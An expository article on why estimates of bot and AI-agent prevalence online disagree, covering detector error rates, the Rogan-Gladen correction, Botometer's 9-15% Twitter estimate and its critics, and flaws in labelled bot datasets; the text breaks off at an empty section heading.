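# How much online activity comes from AI agents, and why past estimates failed

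## What is being counted, and why rare classes are hard to count

A bot is software that acts online without a person performing each action. It may post the weather every hour, copy prices from shops or argue about an election under an invented name. Researchers have been trying to detect and count bots since about 2010. The problem now extends to AI agents, which use a large language model (the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT) to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

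Published estimates of bot activity vary widely. In 2022, Twitter said that fewer than 5% of its accounts were bots, while Elon Musk's legal team claimed in its countersuit that 33% of "visible accounts" were, as Silicon UK reported in *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle*. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol et al., 2017) had estimated 9% to 15% for Twitter. A 2026 figure for web traffic as a whole is 57.5%.

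These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things in different units. But even two teams that count the same thing in the same unit can get results that differ by a factor of three, because detectors make mistakes, and those mistakes can outnumber the real cases when the thing being counted is rare.

### Four things under one name

Headlines about "bots" and "AI accounts" tend to lump together scripted bots, accounts run by a language model, people who post AI-written text, and AI agents that act for a user.

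A scripted bot follows rules that its operator (the person or organisation that runs it) wrote beforehand, such as reposting anything with a certain hashtag or answering a certain word with a link. Many scripted bots disclose that they are bots. A social bot is an automated account that passes as a person on a social platform.

In an LLM-driven account, a large language model writes the posts and at least partly decides what to post. Some of these accounts can be identified from their posts. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024), a study of Twitter, identified one group by phrases its members had posted, such as "as an AI language model".

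When a manager has a chatbot draft a LinkedIn post and then publishes it, a machine wrote the text but a person runs the account, so no bot is involved. When an AI agent acts for a user, the account belongs to a real person, with a real name and payment card, but software controls it for perhaps ten minutes to book or buy something. A browsing agent is an AI agent that does this by clicking, typing and scrolling on websites.

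Each method detects a different part of this activity. A detector of AI-written text flags both the manager and the LLM-driven account, but misses a scripted bot that reposts human sentences. A classifier based on posting rhythm and follower counts may well catch the scripted bot and miss the other two. Neither method can detect the agent that buys a train ticket, because it publishes nothing and leaves traces only in the website's server logs.

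*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports on a browser extension from the detection company GPTZero. Between July and October 2026, the extension flagged as AI 18% of the posts it scanned on five platforms, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. These percentages are shares of posts whose text looks machine-written, so the LinkedIn figure could be 42% even if people ran every account there.

Older terms had the same problem. Yang and Menczer, in an article republished by Inforrm, write that people use "fake account", "spam account" and "bot" interchangeably, although a fake account impersonates someone, a spam account mass-produces promotional content, and a person may run either one by hand. They also describe "cyborg" accounts, which a human and a program jointly control. Any yes-or-no count of bots has to either include or exclude these accounts.

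### The unit and the list

Even after the class is defined, the share depends on the denominator. An invented platform with 1,000 registered accounts, observed for a week, can serve as an example.

| Unit | Total | From bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Accounts active that week | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Posts | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| Views of posts | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
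| Web requests to the server | 600,000 | 360,000 | 60% |
| Operators of accounts | 903 | 3 | 0.3% |

Eighty of the 100 bot accounts are dormant. The other 20 post 40 times each, while the 380 active people post about three times each, and hardly anyone reads the bots' posts. Software makes 60% of the requests because the server also answers search-engine crawlers and price-copying programs that have no accounts. Three operators own all 100 bot accounts. All six shares are correct. An advertiser who pays for human attention wants the 5% or the 3%, the engineer who pays for the servers wants the 60%, and an investigator trying to shut the operation down wants the three operators.

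Real data show the same effect, but its size varies. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022), a survey of published estimates, cites a study of tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections that classed 21.1% of accounts as bots and traced 30.6% of the tweets to them. The Twitter accounts with AI-generated faces made up 0.021% to 0.044% of accounts and posted nearly the same share of tweets, 0.022% to 0.053%. Converting a share of accounts into a share of posts therefore requires knowing how much the bots post.

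Every count also needs a sampling frame, the list or stream it draws from, which supplies the denominator. Outside researchers could use a live stream of about 1% of public tweets, in which an account appears only if it tweets. Twitter's own figure referred to accounts that logged in on a given day, including those that only read. Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, suggests that the large number of these read-only accounts may explain why Twitter's figure was lower. Varol could not find a public total of registered accounts.

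The same article shows that the estimated share of bots can more than double, with the same tweets and the same classifier, depending on how the frame treats accounts that no longer exist. Varol took an archived stream of tweets and scored the accounts with a light version of Botometer, a widely used bot classifier. Among the accounts that still existed, 8.6% looked like bots. But 11.3% of the accounts had vanished over the previous year, and Twitter removes bots. Counting every vanished account as a bot gave about 20%. Scoring all the accounts on the profile data stored with their old tweets gave 16.5%.

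Sampling frames chosen by topic cause a different problem. Ferrara averages published estimates of the bot share of accounts and gets about 12.5% for all of Twitter. Yet most of those estimates come from studies of accounts tweeting about an election or a political leak, where operators have the most reason to use bots. Only the 2017 estimate covers the platform at large, and it includes only the more active English-language accounts. The average therefore probably doesn't estimate the bot share of any particular population. Cui's 18% comes from posts that appeared in the feeds of people who had installed an AI detector, and those feeds may not be typical.

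### What a flag is worth

Once a team has fixed the class, the unit and the frame, it still has to estimate the prevalence, which is the true share of bots among the accounts in the frame. It cannot inspect every account by hand, so it runs a detector. Most detectors give each account a score and classify it as a bot if the score is above a threshold.

To find out how often this goes wrong, the team needs ground truth, which means accounts whose labels it knows to be correct independently of the detector. It can then measure two rates on those accounts. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of bots that the detector flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of humans that it leaves unflagged. Humans it does flag are false positives.

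Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, a prevalence of 2%, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The detector would flag 1,800 of the bots and 5% of the 98,000 humans, which is 4,900 people. It would therefore flag 6,700 accounts, or 6.7% of the total, more than three times the true share. Only about 27% of the flagged accounts would be bots, so a journalist who looked up one of them at random would most likely find a human.

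In general, with p for the prevalence and q for the flagged share:

q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the bots the detector catches, and the second is the humans it wrongly flags. When bots are rare, 1 − p is close to one, so the second term barely changes however few bots there are. This detector would still flag 5% of accounts on a platform with no bots.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, met the problem in medicine. They showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease, and they gave the adjustment, which amounts to solving the equation for p. Multiplying out gives q = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp). Moving the last term to the left and dividing then gives:

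p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the example this is 0.017 divided by 0.85, which returns the true 2%.

The correction is reliable only if the team knows Se and Sp. If the true specificity is 95% but the team assumes 94%, the same 6.7% flag rate corrects to 0.8% instead of 2%. Assuming 96% gives 3.1%, and assuming 93% gives a negative number of bots. An error in sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% moves the estimate from 2% to 2.3%. At this prevalence, a small error in specificity shifts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, because there are 49 humans for every bot.

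Estimating specificity precisely therefore requires many known humans. If the team tests its detector on 1,000 of them, sampling error alone gives the prevalence estimate a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.6%, even if the detector has scored every account on the platform. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 percentage points would take about 60,000 known humans, and they would have to resemble the platform's users.

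Medical researchers have the same problem, even with far better ground truth than anyone has for bots. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, both from a separate validation study, the estimate falls to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

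A Stanford study caused a public argument in the spring of 2020. The team tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for signs of coronavirus infection, and 50 of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. *Seroprevalence and test characteristic meta-analysis* lists thirteen measurements of the test's specificity, ranging from 93.5% to 100%. At a specificity of 98.5%, false positives could account for all 50 results even if nobody in the county had been infected. The Stanford team estimated an infection rate between 0.7% and 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widens that interval to 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's error rates to differ between laboratories. The thirteen measurements pooled give a specificity of 99.5%, which is good, but the infection was so rare that even a false positive rate of 0.5% mattered.

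The study of AI-generated faces sampled 254,275 accounts from Twitter's live stream on one day in June 2023. The image generators used for such profiles put the eyes in the same place in every picture, so the researchers flagged any profile picture with eyes close to that position. This method caught 99.4% of the fakes they already knew about, and it flagged 1,181 accounts in the sample, or 0.46%. Two of the researchers then checked each flagged account and agreed that 54 were highly likely to be generated and that 113 were at least likely, which gives the 0.021% to 0.044% above. They treat that range as a lower bound. The detector therefore flagged fewer than 0.5% of ordinary accounts, but at least nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

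Checking every flag by hand made that estimate usable. This was feasible because there were only about a thousand flags and because a generated face often has a telltale defect, such as an earring that merges with the ear. Text from a current language model may have no comparable defect.

### Good rankings and bad totals

Developers often describe a detector by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because it compares one bot with one human at a time, the AUC is the same whether bots make up half of all accounts or one in a thousand. It also doesn't involve a threshold for labeling an account a bot, but an estimate of the total number of bots depends on both that threshold and the share of accounts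 that are bots.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) showed this in *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* by testing Botometer on accounts that they took to be clear bots or clear humans. The AUC was 0.85, and it didn't change when they resampled the accounts so that bots made up 15%. But at a threshold that an earlier study had used, 41% of the flagged accounts in the resampled set were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. Together, these rates imply that it flagged about 5% of the accounts, although 15% were bots.

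Errors can also cancel. If a detector misses exactly as many bots as it wrongly flags humans, the flagged share equals the prevalence. For the detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, this happens only when one account in three is a bot. The detector overstates prevalence below that share and understates it above. The Pew Research Center, which estimated how many links on Twitter came from bots, said it had set its threshold to get the overall average right, not to judge individual accounts. That is a reasonable aim, but the errors cancel only in a population with a similar share of bots, and that share is unknown. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call the practice circular because choosing a threshold amounts to assuming a prevalence.

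Adding up a classifier's scores as if they were probabilities avoids the need for a threshold, but the total can be wrong if the scores are not calibrated. Wu and Resnick (2024) tested this on simulated data in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. A strong classifier scored 20,000 items, 20% of which belonged to the class being counted, and the scores implied a share of 39.7%. The classifier ranked the items well, but a score of 0.8 did not mean that 80% of such items belonged to the class. Wu and Resnick then sampled up to 2,000 items from across the range of scores and used their true labels to estimate what share of items at each score belonged to the class. This brought the estimate down to 20.4%. The same method with a weak classifier gave 19.7%, with a wider interval. A mediocre detector can therefore give a decent total, provided that someone labels a fresh sample from the population being measured.

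Estimates can go wrong when old labels are reused on new data, because this requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. One option is to assume that members of the class still score as they did before, and that non-members do too. The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on this assumption. The other is to assume that an item with a given score is as likely to belong to the class as it used to be. Wu and Resnick compared the two in simulations. In one, the first assumption was true and the true share in the new dataset was 60%. With a weak classifier, the first assumption gave an estimate of 60.5% and the second gave 23.9%. In another, the second assumption was true and the true share was 33.4%, but the first assumption gave 98%. The errors were smaller with a strong classifier.

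Neither assumption looks safe for bots. Operators change their software to escape detection, which lowers sensitivity. A new language or topic brings in people whose habits differ from those the detector was developed on, which lowers specificity. A count based on last year's error rates could therefore be too high or too low.

### Incidents without a denominator

A regulator or platform that oversees AI agents needs to know the total amount of agent activity to tell whether harm is becoming more common, because harmful cases are reported as counts. Suppose reports of fraud involving agents rise from 40 in one quarter to 80 in the next. If agents carried out one million sessions in the first quarter and four million in the second, the rate of fraud halved. If they carried out only 1.2 million in the second, the rate rose by two thirds. The overseer would want to respond quite differently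 in these two cases, but can't tell from the reports alone which one occurred.

If the number of agent accounts is uncertain, the rate of fraud per agent account is uncertain too. Suppose a platform with ten million accounts has traced 60 frauds to accounts run by AI agents, and that the detector from the worked example, now trained to find agents, again flags 6.7% of accounts. If the detector's specificity is 96%, the platform has about 314,000 agent accounts and roughly 2 frauds for every 10,000 of them. If it is 94%, there are about 83,000 agent accounts and roughly 7 frauds per 10,000. If human accounts commit 4 frauds per 10,000, a difference of two percentage points in specificity, which the platform may never have measured, determines whether the estimated fraud rate for agents is half the human rate or nearly twice it.

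## The Botometer estimates: 9 to 15% of Twitter accounts

For about a decade, researchers mostly counted Twitter bots with Botometer, a classifier that a group at Indiana University opened to the public in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Anyone with a Twitter account could enter a username and get a score. By 2018 the tool handled more than 250,000 requests a day, and academics had used it to study elections, vaccines and share prices. Its best-known result is the group's 2017 estimate that 9% to 15% of active English-language accounts were bots.

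The group never reported how many of the accounts flagged in that count were bots. Later versions of the tool nevertheless used the 15% as a built-in assumption. Critics who examined the accounts that Botometer had flagged in other studies found almost no bots, but their conclusion that there were none to find goes too far.

### From tweets to a score

Given a username, Botometer downloaded the account's 200 most recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it. The version behind the 2017 estimate then computed 1,150 numbers, called features. These described the account's profile (such as its age and the digits in its name), the accounts it interacted with, the network of retweets and mentions around it, and the timing, grammar and emotional tone of its tweets. No feature directly showed whether software was posting, so the classifier had to learn which traits were more common among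 bots.

Botometer did this with a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an account's features, such as whether the account is less than 60 days old, and ends in a vote for "bot" or "human". An algorithm builds each tree from a different random selection of labeled accounts. The raw score is the share of trees that vote "bot", so 70 votes out of 100 give a score of 0.7.

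Many users took a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) explains why this was wrong and how version 3, released in May 2018, calibrated the score by fitting a curve that converts the share of votes into a probability. Among training accounts with a calibrated score of 0.7, roughly 70% are bots. But about half of the training accounts were bots, so the conversion is right only for a population with a similar share of bots. Calibration also spread out the raw scores, most of which had fallen near the middle of the scale, so the same threshold could flag a very different number of accounts before and after the change.

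To allow for the fact that bots are rarer than that on Twitter, the group added a second number, the "complete automation probability" or CAP. It comes from Bayes' theorem:

CAP = p × B / (p × B + (1 − p) × H)

Here p is the assumed share of accounts that are bots, B is how common the account's score is among bots in the training data, and H is how common it is among humans. If a score is three times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has a 75% chance of being a bot when half of all accounts are bots, a 35% chance when 15% are, and a 14% chance when 5% are.

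| Version | Released | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014 | Trained on one older collection of bots and humans |
| 2 | 2016 | Added hand-labelled accounts; used for the 2017 estimate |
| 3 | 2018 | Added spam bots, purchased followers and celebrities; introduced calibration and CAP |
| 4 | 2020 | Separate random forests for humans and for each type of bot; more training data |

### The 2017 count

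*Online Human-Bot Interactions* used a sample of about 10% of public tweets, collected over three months from October 2015. It included only English-language accounts that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during the three months, or about one a day. This left roughly 14 million accounts and excluded people who tweeted only twice a week.

The team had two collections of labelled accounts. The older one held about 15,000 bots that other researchers had caught with decoy accounts, and 16,000 humans. A classifier trained on it reached an AUC of 0.95 on accounts from the same collection. To test it on newer bots, the team used it to score the 14 million accounts, drew 300 at random from each tenth of the score range, and labelled these 3,000 by hand with the help of four volunteers. The annotators worked from examples, without precise instructions, and took a little over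 half a minute per account. When two of them labelled the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.85 on these 3,000 accounts.

The team then trained new classifiers on each collection and on mixtures of the two. For each classifier, they chose the threshold that sorted the most labelled accounts correctly, then counted the share of the 14 million accounts that scored above it. Training on the older collection gave an estimate of 9%, training on the hand-labelled accounts gave up to 15%, and the mixtures fell in between. The range from 9% to 15% therefore shows how much the estimate changed with the training data, and is not a margin of error. The team thought that even 15% might be too low, because sophisticated bots could have fooled the annotators.

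Later researchers disagree about how much of this anyone checked. Gallwitz and Kreil write that the team got the 15% "without manually verifying those results". *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include two of Botometer's makers, replies that developers have rigorously evaluated most bot detectors on labelled data. Gallwitz and Kreil are describing the count, while the reply is about testing the classifiers. The 2017 team labelled 3,000 accounts by hand and used the labels to train and tune its classifier. After the count, the team also looked at random accounts from several clusters to describe the types of bot, but it published no figure for how many of the 1.3 to 2.1 million accounts above the threshold were bots.

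The hand labels give some idea of the error. When they were weighted to match the 14 million accounts, the first classifier agreed with the annotators on 86% of accounts. The 14% it got wrong is about as large as the share of bots it was meant to estimate. If the error rate was the same at the threshold that produced the 9% estimate, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 23%. It would be 5% if every flagged account was human and the remaining errors were missed bots, and 23% if every error was a missed bot.

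The team also reports that, at the threshold that worked best on the hand-labelled accounts, the classifier flagged 15% of humans and missed 11% of bots. With those error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces a flagged share of 15% to an estimated bot share of zero. That estimate is probably too low, because the labelled sample contained as many accounts from the middle of the score range, where accounts are hard to classify, as from the bottom, where most humans are.

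The team could have made a better estimate without a threshold. The annotators had labelled a random sample from every part of the score range, so the team could have multiplied the share of bots in each part by the number of accounts there and added up the results. Wu and Resnick later tested essentially this method. The team used this weighting to calculate the classifier's accuracy, but used a threshold to estimate the prevalence of bots.

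### The 15% as an assumption

When the group introduced CAP in version 3, they set p to 15%, citing the 2017 estimate. Yang and colleagues describe this as the best they could do, and it was more realistic than the even split of bots and humans in the training data. But a researcher who then used CAP to measure the prevalence of bots was already assuming that 15% of accounts were bots. If the score carried no information, every account would get a CAP of 15%, and the average would seem to confirm the 2017 estimate.

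The assumed prevalence of 15% also affects how high scores are interpreted. In *Botometer 101*, a tutorial for social scientists, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) give the example of a raw score of 0.96 with a CAP of 90%, and write that only 10% of accounts above that score are human. If bots made up 2% of the population instead of 15%, the same evidence would imply that about half of those accounts were human. *Social Bots*, the group's handbook chapter (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024), still gives an estimated prevalence of 9% to 15% and lists 15% as the prevalence used to calculate CAP in version 3.

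The critics also relied on the estimate that 15% of accounts were bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used it to calculate that 41% of flagged accounts would be human. If only 5% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would mean that about 70% of flagged accounts were human.

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that any choice of threshold is circular, and their argument doesn't depend on CAP. A classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it flags an account whenever p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. If half of all accounts are bots, it should flag every score that is more common among bots than among humans. If 15% are bots, it should flag only scores that are at least 5.7 times as common among bots as among humans. A threshold tuned on labelled data therefore suits the mix of bots and humans in those data. The 2017 team gave 2,573 accounts a definite label by hand and labelled 826 of them (32%) as bots,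 which is more than twice its highest estimate of prevalence, 15%.

Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, made much the same argument against Elon Musk's figure of 33%. He said it "doesn't mean anything" without the threshold used to produce it, according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that there is little hope of estimating how common bots are with Botometer or any similar tool. Their argument supports only the narrower conclusion that counting the accounts that score above a threshold is not enough. It does not rule out correcting that count with a freshly labelled random sample, which few Botometer studies did.

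### What people found when they opened the accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recorded Botometer version 3's scores for 4,134 accounts daily for three months in 2019. The accounts belonged to American and German politicians, openly declared bots, and the people and bots that the 2017 team had labelled. The errors depended heavily on the group. In a simulated population of German politicians and mostly English-language bots, where 15% of accounts were bots, a threshold of 0.76 would have missed about 90% of the bots, and 76% of the accounts it flagged would have been human.

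The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the declared bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who scored above the threshold and found one who automatically copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly been active.

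Gallwitz and Kreil first tested Botometer on members of the US Congress, whose identities were not in doubt. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 47% of those on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that Botometer's makers had added these politicians to the training data as examples of humans. Version 3, released between the two tests, recalibrated the score and added 5,970 celebrity accounts labelled as human. Either change could explain the drop.

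Botometer did much worse on less famous people. In the same month that it flagged 0.4% of Congress as bots, it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. Its specificity therefore ranged from 99.6% to about 64% across these groups. It also classed as human 36% of the known bots on a list from *New Scientist* and 60.7% of the bots collected by the website Botwiki.

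Because these groups were hand-picked, Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a published count. Keller and Klinger (2019) had used Botometer to study the Twitter followers of seven German political parties, and reported that the share of social bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers in May 2019 and scored the 521,991 who had tweeted at least once. At Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76, Botometer classified 270,572 accounts, or 51.8%, as bots. At the more common threshold of 0.5, it classified 67% as bots.

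They sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and examined these 109 accounts by hand. They looked at the timing of the tweets, the apps that had sent them and the conversations with other users, and found no social bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only one tweet. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Others had been silent for months or years, or had posted a score from a mobile game.

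The second test used a list of flagged accounts that Dunn and colleagues (2020) had shared. They had scored 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines and counted 197,971, or 3.9%, as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil drew 132 accounts from the list. Eleven no longer existed, and 116 of the remaining 121 were people or organisations that showed no sign of automation, including paediatricians, a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some automation, for example to post job openings or retweet a hashtag about green energy, but none was spreading criticism of vaccines.

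Gallwitz and Kreil also describe two studies in which other researchers checked Botometer's output by hand. In a study of tweets about masks, L. He and colleagues (2021) examined a random sample of 500 users and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of the 500. In a study of attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, Poddar and colleagues (2021) checked 68 flagged accounts and found that one was automated.

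| Population | Checked by | Flagged accounts checked | Bots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | Gallwitz and Kreil | 109 | 0 |
| Accounts tweeting about vaccines | Gallwitz and Kreil | 121 | 5 |
| Accounts tweeting about masks | He and colleagues | 29 | 0 |
| Accounts tweeting about COVID-19 vaccines | Poddar and colleagues | 68 | 1 |

### The makers' replies

Botometer's makers say they had warned against the ways many of these studies used the tool. In the 2022 tutorial, Yang and colleagues advise researchers to label some accounts from their own data before choosing a threshold, and to compare whole distributions of scores where they can. They admit that Botometer performs poorly on inactive accounts, and its website eventually showed a warning for such accounts. They also accuse some critics of picking small sets of accounts with high error rates to discredit the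 whole field.

The tutorial's case study shows why the advice about thresholds is sound. It compared 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies, SHIB and FLOKI, with 2,000 about Apple's shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. At 0.7 the order reversed, because the cryptocurrency scores clustered around 0.6 while more of the Apple scores were close to 1. The tutorial concludes from the two results that the cryptocurrency tweets show more automated activity overall, but that the Apple tweets include more accounts that are highly automated.

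That reading assumes that the scores measure automation equally well in both groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against comparing distributions for this reason. In their data, the distributions had different shapes across populations with the same share of bots, and across groups made up entirely of humans. None of this advice makes the 2017 estimate reliable, because Botometer's makers themselves got it by applying a threshold.

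Cresci and colleagues object more specifically that Gallwitz and Kreil's members of Congress and Nobel laureates are unrepresentative, since teams of staff often run such accounts with special software. This is a fair reason not to apply the 47% to ordinary users, but it doesn't affect the other two tests, which drew on lists of accounts that Botometer had flagged in a real population.

They also argue that the study of German parties was not a true replication, because it used a different version of the model on different accounts. These differences probably explain much of the jump from 9.9% to 51.8%. If Keller and Klinger scored the accounts during the 2017 campaign, they used version 2, and the calibration in version 3 changed what their threshold of 0.76 meant. Twitter also had 20 months to suspend any bots that followed the parties in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil showed that a researcher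 who applied a published threshold to the next version of the tool would have counted about 270,000 accounts as bots, when hardly any were. They did not show that the accounts Keller and Klinger originally counted as bots were human.

Another objection is that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged accounts. This one is weak, because a sample's precision depends on how many accounts it contains and hardly at all on what fraction of the total it covers. If 10% of the flagged accounts had been bots, the chance of finding none in 109 would have been about one in 100,000.

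The two sides also define bots differently. Cresci and colleagues count any account that is at least partly automated, while Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. The broader definition might include an account that automatically copies posts from Facebook, but Gallwitz and Kreil describe only about eight accounts of this kind among the 109, counting those that had posted from a game. The 116 vaccine accounts that showed no automation would not be bots under either definition.

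Deleted accounts affect the estimate somewhat more. Gallwitz and Kreil left out the 11 vaccine accounts that had disappeared and assumed they were like the rest when estimating that about 190,000 of the flagged accounts were human. If all 11 were bots, the estimate falls to about 174,000, and 88% of the flags are still wrong.

The critics overcorrect when they give zero as their best guess for the number of social bots among the German parties' followers. They found none among the 109 flagged accounts they checked, but at 95% confidence, up to 2.7% of the 270,572 flagged accounts could be bots, or about 7,300. They did not examine any of the 251,419 accounts that Botometer left unflagged. They assume that Botometer does no worse than chance, so bots are no more common among the unflagged accounts than among the flagged ones. If that is right, the upper limit for all followers is also 2.7%,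 or about 14,000 accounts.

The assumption may well be wrong here. Botometer gave high scores to accounts that had posted once or gone silent, so the flagged half contained many inactive accounts. A bot that posted every day would have been more likely to be in the other half, and Botometer often missed known bots in Gallwitz and Kreil's tests.

The mask study is more informative here because He and colleagues sampled from all users, flagged or not. They found no bots among 500 users, which puts the upper limit at about 0.6%, provided that the reviewers could recognise a bot. They might miss a well-made one. But people labelled Botometer's training data in much the same way, so its makers can't easily reject such checks without also rejecting much of that data.

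The hand checks show that uncorrected Botometer counts could be too high by a factor of ten or more. They can't replace the 9% to 15% estimate with a new figure, because they tested later versions of the tool on accounts that followed German parties or tweeted about health. Cresci and colleagues list the 2017 estimate among results that have "withstood the test of time", and cite reports and admissions by the platforms as corroboration. However, *Online Human-Bot Interactions* notes that Twitter estimated in 2014 that only 5% to 8.5% of its users were bots. Cresci and colleagues also acknowledge that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and recommend that researchers always check a sample of their results by hand, even with an established tool.

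### What became of the tool

Version 4 reached an AUC of 0.99 when its makers tested it on accounts from the same collections they had used for training. These collections now included the politicians and declared bots that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had assembled to test version 3. Adding those accounts may have improved the classifier, but they could no longer serve as an independent test.

Botometer stopped fetching and scoring accounts itself after Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Its successor, Botometer X, is an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *botometer*, the software's documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. Users can still calculate new scores if they supply the account data themselves, according to the university's *Botometer Pro Api*.

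Nobody can now fully repeat the 2017 count or check the accounts behind it as they were then. By 2019, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser could no longer get scores for 412 of the 2,573 hand-labelled accounts, mostly because the accounts had become private or no longer existed.

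## How accounts get labelled as bots: from spam collections to known LLM-driven accounts

People outside a platform can rarely confirm which of its accounts are bots. The Twitter datasets behind Botometer and its competitors mostly contain accounts that someone labelled by looking at them. Some datasets rely on shortcuts, such as labelling every celebrity as human and every account that posts a blacklisted link as a bot. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined 28 of these datasets and found 58 papers that used at least one. They concluded that detectors trained on the datasets had mostly learned patterns created by how the accounts were collected.

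### One question about earthquakes

One of the most popular datasets, cresci-2017, contains 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots. The best published model for it, a deep neural network that processes tweets, classifies the accounts almost perfectly. Hays and colleagues classified 98% of them correctly with a single rule that labels accounts that have tweeted the word "earthquake" as human and all others as bots.

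The rule works because all the human accounts had tweeted about earthquakes and hardly any of the bots had. On Twitter at large, it would classify nearly everyone as a bot. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which ran an automated account that asked people about their situation when they tweeted about an earthquake. The cresci-2017 dataset labels an account human if its owner answered. That is better evidence than most labels in this field have, so these accounts probably are human.

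Hays and colleagues built equally crude detectors for ten more datasets, using decision trees at most four questions deep. With one exception, the trees came within ten percentage points of the best published accuracy. On twibot-2020, checking whether Twitter had verified the account was enough. Collection for that dataset started from well-known verified users and worked outwards through their connections. Every verified account was automatically labelled human, and crowdworkers judged the rest.

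On caverlee-2011, a decision tree two questions deep reached 91%, helped by each account's creation date. Decoy accounts caught the dataset's bots over about eight months from December 2009, and very few of those bots were more than a month old when the collection began. The classifier behind Botometer's 9% estimate was trained on this collection, so its AUC of 0.95 may partly reflect the age of the accounts.

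| Dataset | Accuracy of simple tree | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy after training on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2015 | 98% | 99% | 83% |
| cresci-2017 | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| yang-2013 | 96% | 99% | 62% |
| caverlee-2011 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| twibot-2020 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| feedback-2019 | 80% | 81% | 56% |
| gilani-2017 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| rtbust-2019 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

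If simple rules worked because bots really were easy to recognise, a model trained on one dataset would also work on the others. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on each dataset and tested it on every other one. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a model that guesses. Most of the results were close to 50%, and some were well below it. A model can score below 50% when the bots are the busiest accounts in one dataset and the quietest in another.

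Training on all the datasets but one helped little, as the last column of the table shows. The two Cresci datasets are exceptions, but they share some accounts. These forests used only four numbers per account (followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships), because few others were available in nearly every dataset. Even on accounts from the datasets they were trained on, they reached only 71% to 83%. Part of the gap between the last two columns therefore comes from using so few numbers, but the further drop on unseen datasets does not. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test for their handbook chapter and also got low AUCs for many pairs of datasets.

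Botometer's makers responded by adding datasets and, in version 4, by training a separate forest for each type of bot. That helps only if collections of the same type resemble each other. Hays and colleagues trained a tree, again at most four questions deep, to tell which of seven spam-bot collections an account had come from. It was right for 97% of the accounts. If the collections had been fair samples of Twitter's spam bots, no tree could have told them apart. An eighth collection would therefore probably cover only one more small part of the platform.

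Error rates measured on these datasets are therefore probably not safe to use in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### What labellers can recognise

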